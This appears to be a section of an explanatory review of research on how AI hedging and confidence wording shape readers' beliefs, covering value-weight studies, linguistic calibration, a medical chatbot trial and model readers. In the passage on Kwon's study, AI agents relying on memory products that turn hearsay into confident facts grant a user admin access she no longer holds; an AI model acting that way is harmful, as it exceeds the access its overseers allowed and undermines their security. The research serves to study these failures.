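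### Which goals changed?

People can change their wording in the same way for different reasons, and something similar may be true of models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues looked for such differences by fitting Yoon and colleagues' formula for polite speech to language models' word choices (*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, 2025).

They described situations in which someone asks a speaker for an opinion on something, such as a cake they baked. The speaker's real opinion was a rating from one to five stars. The model chose what the speaker would say from eight options (four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing"). They used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, to making the listener feel good, and to appearing to care about these goals.

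They tracked these weights through preference training in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One training dataset, from Anthropic, covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The other, UltraFeedback, concentrates on following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. As they had predicted, Anthropic's data led to more weight on the listener's feelings, and UltraFeedback to more weight on information.

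However, the choice of data mattered less than the choice of starting model. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout, whichever data it was trained on. A developer who compared a cautious model from one family with a blunt model from another could therefore mistake a difference between families for an effect of safety training. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, so a study that saved only a few late checkpoints could miss most of the change.

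The experiment doesn't isolate harmlessness. Anthropic's data contains both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and it differs from UltraFeedback in other ways, including that people judged its comparisons while AI models judged UltraFeedback's. Both starting models had already learned to follow instructions. The task is also very different from giving medical advice. The researchers tried letting models write their own remarks, but smaller models didn't produce varied enough alternatives for the formula. No people read the models' choices, so the weights describe how the models select words, not what anyone would understand from them.

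### Do readers end up with the right beliefs?

If readers of a hedged answer think a danger less likely, that could be an improvement or a mistake, depending on how likely the danger really is. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed judging a text by the accuracy of the forecasts people make after reading it.

In their setup, a user asks a model for a paragraph on some topic. Later, the user faces a related question and uses the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest version, this means that for every level of confidence β,

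P(reader's top answer is right | reader's confidence in it = β) = β

A text is well calibrated for a particular reader when that reader's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Answers the reader is 70% confident in, for example, should be right 70% of the time. The same text could be well calibrated for someone who takes "may" as real doubt and badly calibrated for someone who ignores it.

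To measure how far readers are from this ideal, researchers sort their forecasts into groups by confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

The two invented chatbots, one that hedged from doubt and one that hedged from policy, show how this works. If a reader has learned from the first chatbot that hedged answers are right 58% of the time and plain ones 94%, the reader's error with that chatbot is zero. The second chatbot hedges 740 of its 1,000 answers. Its hedged answers are right 84% of the time and its plain ones 92%. A reader who keeps the same beliefs is off by 26 points on hedged answers and 2 points on plain ones, so the error is 0.74 × 26 + 0.26 × 2, or about 20 percentage points.

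The formula has two weaknesses for studying caution. It gives the same error whether readers are too confident or too doubtful. Reporting the average of confidence minus accuracy as well would solve this. The error can also be zero when readers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, for example if they were 86% confident in every answer from a chatbot that is right 86% of the time. Band and colleagues therefore also checked that their readers' confidence varied and that accuracy rose with it.

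Researchers trained Llama 2 7B to use wording that leaves readers as confident as they should be. First, they sampled many answers to the same request and had another model summarize them, stating confidence according to how often each claim appeared. Llama learned to imitate these summaries. Then they rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 60% of the time. If readers end up 90% confident in it, the average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1, or −0.98. If they end up 60% confident, the average is −0.67, the highest possible, so the reward favours wording that conveys 60% confidence.

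The trained model gave readers much better calibrated forecasts than a version of Llama trained only to be factual, and it was at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions that the model hadn't trained on.

The model achieved this partly by writing things like "I estimate with 75% confidence", which few people would say in conversation. The researchers also told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the test measures how well a text conveys confidence to someone who depends on it completely. The test covers only beliefs about facts, so a chatbot could pass while leaving users unsure what it recommends or who would be to blame.

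### When people question the chatbot themselves

In most of these experiments, people read an answer that somebody else has chosen. Ordinary users first have to describe their own problem, and they can describe it poorly before the wording of any answer has an effect.

In a randomised study from Oxford, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Some had help from one of three language models, while a control group did not. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since revised to cover newer work), people with a model were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, such as whether to seek care, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions, even though the models performed strongly on their own.

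This is good evidence that a model's score on medical questions doesn't show what its users will learn. The gap can remain even when users have medical training. The same paper describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which 50 physicians did not reason significantly better with a language model than with conventional resources, although the model did well alone.

But the Oxford study can't show how much of the gap comes from hedges or impersonal phrasing. Bean and colleagues found that people and models exchanged incomplete information, and that people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. Clearer wording from the model wouldn't fix the first problem, because a model can't take into account a symptom the user hasn't mentioned. Wording could contribute to the second, since a user who reads that a condition "may be worth considering" might not realize that the model ranks it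 as the most likely one. But that difficulty could equally come from long lists of possibilities or from users trusting their own first guess, and the study didn't compare different phrasings of the same suggestion.

A small change to this design would test the effect of wording directly. All participants would talk to the same model, and a program would reword the model's final message for a random half of them, keeping the facts the same. Rewording earlier messages too would be closer to real use, but it could change what participants type next. The two groups would then receive different information as well as different wording, and researchers couldn't tell which had caused a difference in the participants' decisions.

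### Can language models stand in for readers?

Paying hundreds of people to read each version is expensive, so researchers may want a language model to read the answers instead. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) describes one way this could fail. Some AI agents use memory products that rewrite conversations as short facts for later use. Kwon gave two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, remarks like "a user mentioned Alice was promoted". Both turned the hearsay into a confident fact every time, such as "Alice's clearance is admin", while a system that stored the original words never did.

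The agents that relied on these memories then gave Alice access she shouldn't have had, without any attacker involved. In some tests, Alice had been an administrator but had since lost that status, and the memory never received the correction. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

If a study of hedging uses a model to extract the claims from each answer and then rate how likely they sound, the extraction step may remove the hedges. A hedged answer and a plain one would then get the same rating, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference.

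Models do respond to a hedge that reaches them intact, but not all in the same way. Kwon put different versions of a false memory about Alice directly into the prompt and recorded how often each model wrongly gave her access:

| Memory | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
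| "rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The figures in the first row are identical because of the mix of requests the models received. Neither Claude model granted access when a statement contained "probably", while the other models still sometimes did. Most of the models treated "reportedly" much like a plain statement. Researchers' conclusions about a hedge could therefore depend on which model they used, although refusing access because of "probably" may be sensible security.

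Other models can give hedging too much weight. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used GPT-4.1 mini to classify whom an answer blamed. It labelled 40% of a set of test answers as giving no verdict, while two people labelled 15% and 19% that way. The researchers think it probably mistook hedged verdicts for a refusal to judge. In their main experiment, retelling a dispute in the third person changed models' verdicts 27% of the time, even though the events were the same. Models may therefore react strongly to impersonal wording, and not necessarily as people would.

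Running a model many times doesn't show how different people would read an answer. Kwon's models ran at a setting that makes them give the same output each time, so 392 readings of one answer would be identical. Adding randomness would produce some variety, but it wouldn't reproduce the differences between a nervous patient, a pharmacist and someone who has learned to ignore every "may".

Model readers work better on simpler tasks. Band and colleagues found that their simulated readers agreed closely with human ones, but the texts in their study often stated a percentage, which a reader only has to find. It is harder to work out what "caution may be advisable" recommends.

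Before replacing human raters with a model, researchers should test both on the same pairs of answers and compare how much the wording changes their ratings, as well as the ratings themselves. Suppose people rate one danger at 60 after a plain answer and 50 after a hedged one, and another danger at 30 and 20. A model unaffected by hedging rates the first danger at 60 both times and the second at 30 both times. Its ratings have a correlation of 0.95 with people's, even though it does not reproduce the 10-point drop that hedging caused in both pairs.
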